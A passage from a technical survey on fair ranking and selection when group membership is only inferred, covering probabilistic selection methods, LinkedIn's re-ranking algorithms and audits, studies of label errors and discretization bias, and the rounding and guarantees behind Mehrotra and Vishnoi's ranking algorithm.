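| Race guessed from surnames | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Gender guessed from images | 0.48 | 0.79 or less | 0.86 |

In the first test, 40% of a simulated pool of 500 people belonged to a minority group, and scores were unrelated to group membership. About 40% of the people labeled as minority were from the majority, while only about 10% of the majority labels were wrong. Choosing 50 people with each label to make the selection fair therefore gives about 30 + 5 = 35 members of the minority, which is less fair than the 40 or so chosen when the labels are ignored.

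The second test used 2,000 simulated job candidates, and the target was proportional representation. Black candidates had unfairly low scores. Mehrotra and Celis flipped each person's recorded race with a probability that rose from 0 to 50%. All the methods did well without noise. At 50%, the recorded race is useless, but a candidate's score and qualifications still carry some information about race. The method that used race probabilities based on all three kept its fairness measure above 0.94 at every noise level, though its total score fell as the noise grew. A version that gave everyone with the same recorded race the same probability ended up no fairer than selection without fairness limits, because it ignored scores.

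For the surname test, Mehrotra and Celis drew 1,000 people from US census data on surnames and aimed to select 25 from each of four racial groups. Each person's score was a family income drawn from the distribution for their race. The fairest selections lost as much as a third of the total score. They drew each person's true race from the same surname probabilities that the algorithm used, so the test could not measure how much harm inaccurate surname data would do.

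The image test is more realistic on that point. It used Google image results for 41 occupations in which at least 80% of the pictures showed the same gender, and aimed to balance pictures that matched the stereotype with pictures that did not. Mehrotra and Celis took the probabilities from a face classifier and calibrated them on a broader set of 96 occupations, so the probabilities were inaccurate for the stereotyped ones. The method still improved the balance from 0.48 to 0.86, which means the average gap fell from 52 pictures to 14.

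In the surname test, the method also had roughly the same advantage over the others when choosing 20 people instead of 100. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for selections this small, so the method works considerably better in practice than its theory suggests.

### What a ranking can borrow

The most useful idea for ranking is that expected counts are weighted sums. With $R_{ij}$ equal to 1 if person $i$ is in position $j$, and $P_{i\ell}$ the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $\ell$, Mehrotra and Vishnoi write

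$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{members of }\ell\text{ in the top }k\big]=\sum_i\sum_{j\le k}P_{i\ell}R_{ij}.$$

A designer can put these sums into a linear program, just as in selection. Suppose the first four people on a list have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of belonging to B. The expected numbers from B in the top 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 and 1.9, and the expected numbers from A are 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1. Equal representation limits each group to 1, 1, 2 and 2 people. The list exceeds B's limit at position 2 and A's at position 4, each by 0.1.

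A ranking therefore needs slack too, and, like Mehrotra and Vishnoi's tolerances, the slack has to be proportionally larger for short prefixes.

### Why the rounding does not carry over

The rounding error in selection is small only because there are few constraints. With one attribute, the number of fractions is at most the number of groups. If the employer sets separate limits for sex, with two values, and race, with four, the maximum rises to 5. A ranking has many more constraints because it has a limit for every group at every position.

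Even one limit can make the best solution fractional. Suppose two applicants compete for two positions, and the higher scorer has a 0.9 probability of belonging to group A while the other has a 0.1 probability. If the expected number of members of A in first place may be at most 0.5, the best solution assigns half of each applicant to each position. All four entries in the table are then 0.5, and rounding them up would put both applicants in both positions.

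For the recruiter's list of 100, the same constraint count allows up to about 300 fractions. The constraints are 100 rules that each position holds one person, up to 100 for people whose placements add up to exactly one place, and up to 100 group limits that hold exactly. A ranking algorithm therefore needs a different rounding method that fills every position exactly once and keeps the expected counts close to their limits at every prefix.

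The rounding method that Esmaeili and colleagues use for clusters might offer a partial solution for two groups. A designer could treat each page of ten results as a cluster and round the assignments of people to pages. The expected count on each page would then be off by at most one person, but these errors could add up to 10 people over ten pages. The method also wouldn't determine the order within each page.

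Mehrotra and Celis suggest something similar in their own paper. Their method extends to rankings with limits at a few prefixes, such as the end of each page, if the designer fills the first page, then the second, and so on. The shortest prefix determines the guarantee. With $g$ prefixes, the first of which has length $k_1$, the chance of failure is at most

$$4gp\,e^{-\delta^2k_1/3}.$$

For two groups, ten pages, a slack of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the first page would need to hold about 8,900 people.

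### Why a fair set can make an unfair list

For image search, Mehrotra and Celis propose selecting a balanced set for each page and then sorting it by score. Suppose the recruiter's first page has five applicants from A with scores of 90 to 94 and five from B with scores of 80 to 84. The set is balanced, but sorting puts all five members of A above all five members of B. The list breaks the limit for equal representation at the second position. With logarithmic weights, the members of B get 46% less exposure than the members of A.

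This would happen even if every label were correct. The problem remains when scores are unrelated to group membership, because there is then a 44% chance that the first two people on the page come from the same group. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used the sorted-set method as a baseline for their ranking algorithm, and it was less fair than their algorithm on both of their real datasets.

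## What happens when inferred labels are fed to existing fair ranking algorithms

An employer whose only labels are guesses can give them to an existing fair re-ranker as if they were correct. LinkedIn has used inferred gender this way in its recruiter search. Researchers who tested the practice disagree about whether it does more good than harm.

### How LinkedIn's algorithms build a list

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes four re-ranking algorithms developed at LinkedIn. Given a target share $p_g$ for every group $g$, each algorithm is designed to put at least $\lfloor p_g k\rfloor$ members of the group (that is, $p_g k$ rounded down) in the top $k$, for every $k$. If the target for women is 40%, the top 4 needs at least one woman and the top 5 needs at least two.

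DetConstSort goes through the values of $k$ in increasing order. Whenever a group's minimum rises, the algorithm puts that group's best remaining candidate in the next empty position and records the current $k$ as the lowest position allowed for that candidate. The new candidate then keeps swapping with the person directly above as long as the new candidate has the higher score and the swap does not push the other person below their recorded limit. If several groups' minimums rise at the same $k$, the algorithm inserts the highest scorer first.

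This example applies the procedure to the five applicants from the start of the report: three men with scores of 10, 9 and 8, and two women with scores of 7 and 6. The targets are 60% men and 40% women.

| $k$ | Minimum men, women | Step | List so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Nothing to add | Empty |
| 2 | 1, 0 | Add M10 | M10 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | Add W7, who may go no lower than third | M10, W7 |
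| 4 | 2, 1 | Add M9, who swaps with W7 | M10, M9, W7 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | Add M8, who cannot pass W7, then W6 | M10, M9, W7, M8, W6 |

The result is the best order under proportional representation. Suppose the software guesses from M9's name that he is a woman, and sets the targets to match its guesses, at 40% men and 60% women. Because of this one error, M9 fills the first place reserved for a woman, and the same procedure returns the original score order, M10, M9, M8, W7, W6, with both women at the bottom.

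### What LinkedIn deployed

LinkedIn put a simpler algorithm, DetGreedy, into its product. DetGreedy fills one position at a time. If any groups are about to fall below their minimums, it picks the highest scorer from those groups. Otherwise it picks the highest scorer from any group still below its maximum, $p_g k$ rounded up. Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups but can fail with four or more, whereas DetConstSort meets them with any number. In their simulations, DetGreedy lost the least utility. DetGreedy makes the same mistake as DetConstSort with the mislabeled M9.

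For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters. The target for each search was the gender mix of the candidates who matched it. The share of representative searches, in which every gender met its minimum at every position, rose from 33% to 95%.

LinkedIn also measured skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top $k$ to its target share. The average skew of the worst-off gender in the top 100, called MinSkew, rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which means that gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the system to all Recruiter users.

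The system counted candidates by inferred gender, so these figures presumably measure balance between the inferred groups. Geyik and colleagues left the problem of obtaining reliable labels to future work.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited the live system without LinkedIn's help. Using a cheaper version of the recruiting tool, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels agreed with hand labels on 95% of 5,700 profiles.

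In nearly every job-specific search, women had less than their share of the top 25, and the gap had mostly closed by about position 75. For the 12 searches with almost complete data, MinSkew was significantly worse than −0.011 at the end of each of the first four pages. Women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50 from one day to another.

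The comparison with −0.011 is weaker than it looks, because MinSkew can never be above zero and any noise in the auditors' labels makes it more negative. If a top 100 contained 50 women and 50 men, random errors in 5% of the auditors' labels would bring MinSkew to roughly −0.03. But random errors would favor women about as often as men, and women consistently fared worse in the audit. The audit cannot show whether wrong labels inside LinkedIn's system cause the gap at the top of the rankings.

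### The 2021 experiments

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much wrong labels degrade DetConstSort's results. They chose it over DetGreedy because combining race and gender produces more than three groups.

Their main measure of representation, NDKL, compares the mix of groups in every prefix with the target mix:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_{g}D_i(g)\log_2\frac{D_i(g)}{D(g)}$$

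Here $D_i(g)$ is the share of group $g$ in the first $i$ positions, $D(g)$ is its target share, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. A score of 0 means every group's share matches its target at every prefix. Their attention bias ratio divides the average attention of the worst-off group by that of the best-off group, so 1 is ideal.

They first simulated six population mixes. For each, they generated 1,000 people per group with random scores, built a re-ranked list of 300 to match the mix, and varied label accuracy from 10% to 100%. They repeated each test 100 times.

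| Target mix | NDKL with no re-ranking | Attention ratio with no re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 10%, 20%, 60%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Both measures got worse as accuracy fell, and at some accuracies the list was less fair than with no re-ranking. The mix with one large group and three small ones was the hardest. If labels are 70% accurate and the errors spread evenly over the other groups, the group that should have 60% of the list gets about 46%.

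The two equal mixes are a poor test of re-ranking, though. Every simulated group has the same number of people and the same spread of scores, so sorting by score already gives each group about the same share and leaves a re-ranker almost nothing to correct. The NDKL of 0.08 for three equal groups is what a random order would give. It isn't zero because the first few positions can never match the target.

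For their case studies, Ghosh and colleagues used real inference tools and real rankings: 3,251 chess players ranked by international rating, 3,308 American startup founders ranked by early-stage funding raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The sources gave each person's self-reported gender. For race, three crowd workers judged each photo and the majority label was used, so the "true" race labels reflect how others perceive a person.

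Three tools (EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism) guessed race from names, and Genderize guessed gender from first names. DeepFace guessed both from photos. The tools tended to label members of minorities as White, and DeepFace tended to label women as men. Ghosh and colleagues ran DetConstSort on each set of guesses and compared the results with a list that was not re-ranked and a list re-ranked with the correct labels.

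In the chess data, every set of inferred labels produced a much less fair list than the correct labels did, and the labels from EthCNN and Genderize together produced a less fair list than no re-ranking. EthCNN labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White men. DetConstSort filled the places reserved for Hispanic men with the highest-rated people who had that label, many of whom were not Hispanic. Men who were actually Hispanic ended up with a smaller share of the top places than their ratings alone would have given them.

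Women were disadvantaged in a similar way because the name-based tools labeled some highly rated Asian men as women, and these men took places that DetConstSort would otherwise have given to women. With EthCNN, women got less attention than they did in the list with no re-ranking.

Before re-ranking, the founders' ranking was the fairest of the three. Only Asian women were clearly over-represented at the top, and only Hispanic men were clearly under-represented. Re-ranking did not help the Hispanic men, because all five people the tools labeled as Hispanic men were actually White or Asian. NamePrism also mislabeled three high-ranking Black men as White or Asian. DetConstSort therefore counted too few Black men near the top and moved two low-ranking ones up to very high positions, which left Black men over-represented.

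The inferred labels worked better for the equestrians, and the resulting lists came close to the one with correct labels on both overall measures, but individual groups still fared badly. Most tools confused Asian men with White men, so Asian men stayed under-represented. NamePrism was the exception, recognizing six of the seven Asian men. Some White women mislabeled as Asian men rose steeply in the ranking, and Hispanic men, whom the original ranking had not disadvantaged, were worse off after re-ranking.

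The total score of the lists hardly changed in any of the three studies, so an employer who monitored only candidate quality would notice nothing wrong. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that developers should not give inferred labels to fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

### A second look at the chess players

Mehrotra and Vishnoi got a more encouraging result with the same chess data in 2022. They reduced race to White and non-White, combined it with gender to get four groups, and aimed for equal representation in the top 25. DetGreedy and two other algorithms that treated the inferred labels as correct all produced fairer lists than the original ranking.

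More than 80% of the players are White, so a ranking that gives each group an equal share differs greatly from one ordered by rating. Even inaccurate labels can move such a list closer to equal shares. Merging three minorities into one group also means that mistaking a Hispanic player for an Asian one no longer matters.

On simulated data, however, the same algorithms produced less fair rankings than sorting by score without re-ranking. The errors were as uneven as in Mehrotra and Celis's first selection test, with 40% of the minority labels and 10% of the majority labels wrong. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, sorting by score got about 0.75, while the algorithms that treated the labels as correct got at most 0.68 when the limits were close to equal representation.

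### Why the likeliest group is a bad guess

Even when the group probabilities are perfectly accurate, the employer still has to turn each one into a label before an ordinary algorithm can use it. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that the two obvious ways of doing so can both fail badly.

One approach is to assign each person to their more likely group. Suppose the recruiter wants an evenly split list of 100. The pool contains 50 high scorers who certainly belong to group B, 50 equally high scorers who each have a 0.51 probability of belonging to group A, and 50 much lower scorers who certainly belong to A. This approach labels everyone with a 0.51 probability as A, so the algorithm alternates the two sets of high scorers and counts 50 members of each group.

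Only about 25 or 26 of the 50 people labeled A belong to A, so B has about 74 places. The chance that B has 60 or fewer is under one in 10,000. Including low scorers from A could have balanced the list, but the algorithm didn't select them because A's places were already full according to the labels. The average excess here is 49%, while Mehrotra and Vishnoi's proposition is only that such a list will probably exceed a limit by more than 5%.

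### Why drawing groups at random fails too

The other way is to draw each person's group at random according to their probability, so that someone with a 0.51 probability of being in group A gets label A 51% of the time. This would fix the problem in the previous example, because about half the people at 0.51 would get each label.

Now suppose that the pool has 10,000 high scorers, each with a 1% probability of belonging to B, and 100 low scorers from each group whose membership is certain. The random draw labels about 100 of the high scorers as B, which is about the right number. But it picks those people at random, so on average only one of them belongs to B.

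The algorithm needs 50 people labeled B and finds them among those 100. It takes the other 50 from the high scorers labeled A. Everybody on the list has a 1% chance of belonging to B, so the list will contain about one member of B instead of 50.

The algorithm chooses people after the labels are drawn, so it can pick those whose labels happened to be useful. If the recruiter had chosen 100 people before the draw, the labels would have given a fair estimate of how many belong to B. In a large pool, some of the many possible lists will look balanced by luck, and an algorithm that maximizes total score under fairness limits will find the highest-scoring of those. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method avoids the problem by using the probabilities directly.

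### Discretization bias in practice

The rule of assigning each person to their most likely group is widely used commercially. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) studied a file on 261.5 million American voters from the data vendor TargetSmart. The file gives every voter a probability for each race and a single label, which is nearly always the most likely race. Political campaigns and academics use such files to choose whom to contact and to measure discrimination.

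North Carolina asks voters for their race, so Dong and colleagues could check the inferred labels of about 6.4 million people there. The number of voters labeled African-American was 28.2% lower than the number who described themselves that way, a difference of more than 400,000 people. The labels also undercounted Asian voters by 20.1%, Hispanic voters by 14.9% and Native American voters by 32.8%, and overcounted White voters by 10.1%.

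Poorly calibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the African-American shortfall. The other 11.9 points came from discretization, which turns each probability into a label. When most people in a state are White, many Black voters have names and addresses that make White the more likely guess, and the rule labels them all White. Compared with the vendor's own probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of color everywhere except Hawaii, New Mexico and Washington, DC.

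Dong and colleagues compared several rules for North Carolina. The last column is the sum of the gaps between each group's labeled and self-reported shares.

| Rule | Labels that are right | Total gap in group shares |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest group | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Likeliest group, but only if its probability is at least 0.8 | 92.8% of those labeled | 35.2 points |
| Random draw from the probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
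| Labels chosen jointly to match the expected totals | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 to assign a label leaves 32% of voters unlabeled and makes the totals much worse. The joint rule chooses everyone's labels together, so it gives different labels to two people who each have a 50% chance of belonging to either group. It matches the random draw on totals and is almost as accurate as the most-likely-group rule. The remaining 7.4 points come from the probabilities.

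Dong and colleagues prove that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce the bias unless they identify everyone's group with certainty.

Matching totals would help the recruiter with the people at 0.51. About half of them would now get label B, and the list would include about 38 or more members of A on average, up from 25 or 26. Matching totals would not help with the 10,000 people at 1%. The joint rule would label 100 of them as B, and the ranking algorithm would again pick 50 from those. Dong and colleagues advise using the probabilities instead of labels wherever possible.

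### Seven ways to handle a missing attribute

In *Hidden or Inferred*, Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked whether an organization that has no data on people's sex should infer it before ranking them or rank them without it. They compared seven strategies built from three components. ListNet is a standard learning-to-rank model without a fairness objective. DELTR trains a similar model with an added penalty for unequal exposure, and DetConstSort re-ranks results.

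| Strategy | Sex in training | Sex when scoring new people | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Not used | Not used | None |
| LTR | True | Guessed | None |
| Hidden | True | Same value for everyone | None |
| FairLTR (DELTR) | True | Guessed | None |
| Oblivious + FairRR | Not used | Not used | By guessed sex |
| LTR + FairRR | True | Guessed | By guessed sex |
| Hidden + FairRR | True | Same value for everyone | By guessed sex |

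They tested the strategies on law students, basketball players, criminal defendants and Boston Marathon runners, ranking between 992 and 5,226 people in each case. In the main version of the perturbation study, they mislabeled the sex of a fixed share of each group, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and repeated the intermediate levels five times. Two other versions mislabeled members of only one sex. They measured fairness with the true labels, using NDKL and the ratio of the two groups' average exposure.

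With accurate labels, the fair strategies gave more equal exposure than those that ignored sex. They kept this advantage up to an error rate of 15% to 20%, although Olulana and colleagues advise practitioners to assume a limit of about 10%. As errors grew, DELTR became less fair on three of the four datasets, while the re-ranked lists changed little. Olulana and colleagues therefore recommend re-ranking over fair learning to rank when labels are unreliable.

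In this experiment, DELTR takes sex as an input when it scores new people and gives a bonus to the disadvantaged group, so a woman whom the software records as a man loses her bonus. A model that needs labels only for its training penalty would not make this mistake, but the experiment did not include one. The training labels were also correct throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors in them.

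Plain ListNet became fairer when the group labels were wrong. It had learned from biased data to score members of the disadvantaged group lower, so those who were mislabeled avoided the lower scores. Once the labels were wrong for about 30% of each group, the group that had been ahead fell behind on every dataset except the basketball players.

Three case studies replaced the artificial errors with guesses from commercial services that infer sex from names. Gender API recognized at least 96% of the people in each dataset, Behind the Name about 75% to 84%, and Namsor only about 40%. Olulana and colleagues put everyone a service did not recognize into the disadvantaged group, to avoid penalizing members of that group. With Namsor, this recorded 464 male basketball players, 47% of the test set, as women.

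The results broadly agreed with the perturbation study. When re-ranking followed a model trained with sex as an input, exposure stayed fairly constant. When re-ranking followed the oblivious model, exposure moved further from equality as errors increased. DELTR became less fair with less accurate inference services for the basketball players and the runners. For the defendants, DELTR had given the disadvantaged group too much exposure, so errors brought exposure closer to equality.

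### Why the two studies give different advice

Olulana and colleagues call re-ranking robust because its results change little as errors grow, but stable results can still be unfair. Suppose half the labels are wrong, so that they are pure noise. Any stretch of a score-ordered list will then have about the same mix of labels as the whole pool, so DetConstSort will leave the list nearly unchanged and about as unfair as before. On the basketball data, where only 22% of players are women, ignoring sex gave a better NDKL than re-ranking did.

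The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the targets are set. Olulana and colleagues calculated the target shares from the inferred labels. If every label is wrong, DetConstSort treats the men, who are 78% of the basketball players, as women and reserves 78% of the places for them, so the list is the same as with perfect labels. In their simulations, Ghosh and colleagues kept the targets fixed at the true shares. With every label wrong, a fixed target of 22% for women would give 22% of the places to men and 78% to women.

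The studies also differed in the groups they compared. Olulana and colleagues compared men with women, while the 2021 study counted each combination of race and gender as a group if it made up at least 1% of the list. An error rate that is harmless for two large groups can make a small group's label unreliable. For example, suppose a pool of about 3,250 people includes 33 Hispanic men and 2,500 White men. If a tool recognizes every Hispanic man and mislabels just 1% of the White men as Hispanic, 25 of the 58 people with the label, or 43%, will be White.

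The main 2024 results come from errors that affect both sexes at the same rate, but real tools often make more errors in one direction than in the other. When Olulana and colleagues mislabeled only one sex, re-ranking gave mostly similar results, but they again took the targets from the inferred labels. The table shows how uneven errors can matter when the target is fixed, as in a list that alternates between the recorded members of two groups. It assumes that B's share of the high scorers stays the same as far down as the algorithm has to look.

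| B's true share with no re-ranking | With 10% of each group mislabeled | With 30% of each group mislabeled | With 40% of A and 10% of B mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 13% | 11% |
| 20% | 36% | 23% | 20% |
| 40% | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 42% |

When both groups have the same error rate, re-ranking moves B toward half of the list, and more errors only make the improvement smaller. When the error rates differ, re-ranking can do harm. In the last column, a pool that is 40% B appears to be 60% B because many members of A are labeled B. The algorithm then reduces the people labeled B to half of the list, and B's true share falls to 35%. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's simulated data had the same error rates as that column, and re-ranking failed there for the same reason.

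The two sets of advice therefore apply to different situations. Guessing sex from names with 5% errors will probably help the recruiter if few women are near the top of the list, but will help little if the list is already balanced. Guessing membership of a small ethnic group from surnames is much riskier, even with a tool that is 95% accurate overall. Even Olulana and colleagues write that organizations should heavily monitor their use of inference tools or avoid them.

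A recruiter can test this before deployment by asking a sample of applicants for their group, where the law allows it, and comparing their answers with the inferred labels. The recruiter needs a separate error rate for each group among high-scoring applicants, because a single accuracy figure for the whole pool would not distinguish between the columns of the table.

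## Ranking with group probabilities instead of labels

Mehrotra and Vishnoi designed a ranking algorithm that uses each person's group probabilities and never assigns a label. Its inputs are the utilities $W_{ij}$, the group probabilities $P_{i\ell}$ and the limits $U_{k\ell}$. It looks for the highest-utility list that satisfies their $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-constraint. This constraint requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group stays within its limit plus a tolerance at every prefix.

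### Why the exact problem is hard

It is easy to calculate the probability that a finished list meets its representation limits. Suppose its four members have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of belonging to B. Equal representation at every prefix requires one member of each group in the first pair and in the second pair. The probabilities of this are 0.74 for the first pair and 0.66 for the second, so the list has a 49% chance of meeting all its limits. For longer lists with two groups, a computer can go down the list one person at a time and update the probability of each possible number of B members so far.

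Finding the best list is NP-hard, even with two groups. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's proof uses a list in which half the people certainly belong to A. The limit is so loose that the list breaks it only if everyone in the other half also belongs to A. The chance of breaking the limit is then the product of those people's probabilities, so the employer must find the highest-scoring set of people whose probabilities have a product of at most $\delta$. A fast method for this would also determine whether a collection of whole numbers splits into two sets with the same product, as 2, 3, 4 and 6 split into 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, which is a known NP-hard problem.

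The methods for clusters and sets avoid such problems by allowing fractional solutions and then rounding them. This works best if the average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, a property called convexity, which the ranking problem lacks.

Suppose an employer is filling two places from four people, whose probabilities of belonging to group A are 1, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. With a tolerance of one-third, each group may hold up to 1.33 places, and the employer accepts a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. A list of the first and third people has one member of each group 90% of the time, and so does a list of the second and fourth, so both lists pass. Averaging them gives each person half a place. Each group then gets half a place from the first two people. If the other two belong to the same group, that group holds 1.5 places. This happens 18% of the time, so the average fails.

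### Why exact limits on expected counts fail

An obvious approach is to require the expected count of every group to be at most $U_{k\ell}$. Limits on expected counts are easier to handle than limits on actual counts because, as in set selection, they fit into a linear program. If memberships are independent, the actual count in a long prefix will also be close to the expected one.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi show that this can reduce the utility to zero. Suppose only one applicant in the recruiter's pool has any utility for the job, and she certainly belongs to A, while everyone else has a 0.5 probability of belonging to each group. Any list of 100 that includes her has an expected 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 members of A, which is over the limit of 50. The rule therefore excludes her, and every list it allows has a utility of zero.

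Including her barely affects fairness, since it raises the chance that group A has more than 60 of the 100 places from 1.8% to only 2.2%. A slightly looser limit would let her in.

### The program and its guarantee

Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore relax each limit by an amount that depends on the position:

$$\max_{R}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j}R_{ij}W_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le k}P_{i\ell}R_{ij}\ \le\ U_{k\ell}\Big(1+c\Big(1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt c}\Big)\gamma_k\Big)\quad\text{for every }\ell\text{ and }k,$$

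$$\text{where}\quad\gamma_k=12\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{2np}{\delta}\Big)\,\max_{\ell}\frac{1}{\sqrt{U_{k\ell}}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, $p$ is the number of groups, and $c$ is a constant above 1 that the designer chooses. The published program omits the factor $c$ before the inner bracket, but the proof needs it.

Theorem 4.1 applies to any $\delta$ up to 1/2. The program's best ranking satisfies the $(c\gamma,\delta)$-constraint, so the tolerance at position $k$ is $c\gamma_k$. Its utility is at least as high as that of any ranking satisfying the stricter $((c-\sqrt c)\gamma,\delta)$-constraint.

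With $c=4$, the program lets expected counts exceed the limits by a fraction $3\gamma_k$. Two facts then give the theorem:

- If a list meets the program's limits, its actual counts will probably be within $4\gamma_k$ of the original limits.
- If a list's actual counts are within $2\gamma_k$ of the original limits with probability at least $1-\delta$, the list meets the program's limits.

The program therefore considers every list of the second kind, and picks one at least as good as the best of them.

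Both facts hold because a sum of independent draws is usually close to its average. If a group's expected count is at most $U$, the chance that its actual count reaches $(1+\varepsilon)U$ is at most $e^{-U\varepsilon^2/(2+\varepsilon)}$. With $n$ positions and $p$ groups there are $np$ limits, so the proof bounds the chance of breaking each one by $\delta/(2np)$, which keeps the chance of breaking any of them below $\delta$. For 25 positions, two groups and a 10% chance of failure, there are 50 limits, and the chance of breaking each one can be at most 0.1%.

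The second fact follows from the same reasoning in reverse. If the expected count were more than $3\gamma_k$ above the limit, the actual count would almost always be more than $2\gamma_k$ above it, so the list could not have satisfied the stricter constraint.

The tolerance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{U_{k\ell}}$, as in the lower bound for all algorithms, but its constants are much larger.

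### What the constants allow

For 25 positions, two groups and a 10% chance of failure, $\gamma_{25}$ is $12\ln(1000)/\sqrt{12.5}$, or about 23. A tolerance of 1 is enough to let one group take all 25 places, so every ranking satisfies the theorem's bound. With the same groups and chance of failure, $\gamma_k$ falls below 1 only in lists of more than about 62,000 positions.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi also give a sharper version for limits that are at least a fixed fraction $\psi$ of $k$:

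$$\gamma_k=\max_\ell\sqrt{\frac{1}{2\psi\,U_{k\ell}}\ln\frac{2np}{\delta}}.$$

With $\psi=1/2$, this is 0.74 at position 25, which would allow one group up to 21 of the 25 places. But the guaranteed tolerance is $c$ times this figure, and the last step of the proof works only if $c$ is about 4. The tolerance is therefore about 3, which again rules out nothing. The guarantee begins to rule out some rankings in lists of a few hundred.

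A direct calculation does much better. Even if every place is a coin toss between the groups, the chance that either group has more than 17 of the 25 places is only 4%.

In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi set $\gamma_k$ to one-twentieth of $1/\sqrt{U_{k\ell}}$, which is 0.014 at position 25, instead of using either formula. This raises the limit on the expected count from 12.5 to 12.7. For the recruiter's list of 100, the slack is about a third of a person, which is too little to include the one useful applicant with certainty. The linear program could still assign her 0.71 of a place, and rounding would then include her about 71% of the time.

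The theorem justifies the form of the program, but no proof covers the settings that work in practice. A designer could set tight limits on expected counts, produce a list, and calculate the exact chance that it breaks each original limit. This calculation avoids the loose constants, but it is only as accurate as the group probabilities.

### From fractions to a list

Deciding whether any ranking that gives each person exactly one position meets the program's limits is NP-hard because of the group probabilities, as in set selection. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) studies how to combine several rankings into one fair top $k$ when every candidate's group is known and the limits apply only to the top $k$ as a whole. Its linear program has a best solution made of whole numbers, so no rounding is necessary. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's linear program can give a person 0.3 of first place and 0.7 of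 fourth, so they need a way to turn the fractions into a ranking.

Rounding each entry independently, so that an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose two applicants each have probability 0.5 of getting each of two positions. Rounding the four entries gives 16 equally likely outcomes, and only two are rankings. The others leave a position empty, put two people in one position or place one person twice.

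Another idea is to write the table of fractions as a weighted average of whole rankings, which is always possible, and draw one of them according to the weights. Every draw is a valid ranking, but it can be very unfair. In the earlier example, where the best woman and the best man share first place and so on down the list, the draw can produce an all-female or all-male list.

In that example, the designer could toss a separate coin for each position instead, but this is not always possible. In the following table, every position is half female and half male:

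| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | ½ | | | ½ |
| M1 | ½ | | ½ | |
| W2 | | ½ | ½ | |
| M2 | | ½ | | ½ |

If W1 comes first, the order must be W1, W2, M1, M2. If M1 comes first, the order must be M1, M2, W2, W1. No other complete ranking uses only the placements in the table, so the top two are always of the same sex.

The table is an example of an obstacle that Rohwedder, Rouhani and Wennmann (2025) describe for cycles of any even length in *Cost Preserving Dependent Rounding for Allocation Problems*. Such a cycle has only two complete matchings, and in both the error can be proportional to the cycle's length. Independent rounding would give an error of only about the square root of the length.

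Mehrotra and Vishnoi use a rounding method that Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen published in 2011. It also starts from a weighted average of whole rankings, but merges them instead of drawing one:

1. Compare the first two rankings. Their differences form chains, in which one ranking has X where the other has Y, and has Y where the other has Z, and so on.
2. Cut long chains into short stretches, dropping one placement at each cut.
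3. Pick a stretch at random and switch it from one ranking's version to the other's, with odds that depend on the rankings' weights. Repeat until the two rankings agree.
4. Merge the result with the third ranking, then the fourth, and so on.

Each random choice changes only a short stretch of the ranking, so the errors tend to cancel. In the four-person example, dropping one placement allows a ranking of W1, M2 and W2, with the fourth position left empty.

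Theorem 4.3 covers the whole algorithm, for utilities between 0 and 1 and any constant $d$ above 2. The output satisfies an $(O(d\gamma),\delta)$-constraint, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its utility is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)V-\tilde O\big(\sqrt{dn}\big),$$

where $V$ is the utility of any ranking that satisfies the $((d-\sqrt d)\gamma,\delta)$-constraint. The symbol $O$ hides a constant, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors as well. A larger $d$ preserves more of the utility but loosens the fairness guarantee.

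The hidden constants are large. The proof uses a tolerance of $40d\gamma_k$, which is over 1,800 at position 25 and falls below 1 only in lists of more than a billion positions. For a list of 100 with two groups, $d=4$ and a 10% chance of failure, the amount subtracted from the utility can reach 223, although the total utility cannot exceed 100.

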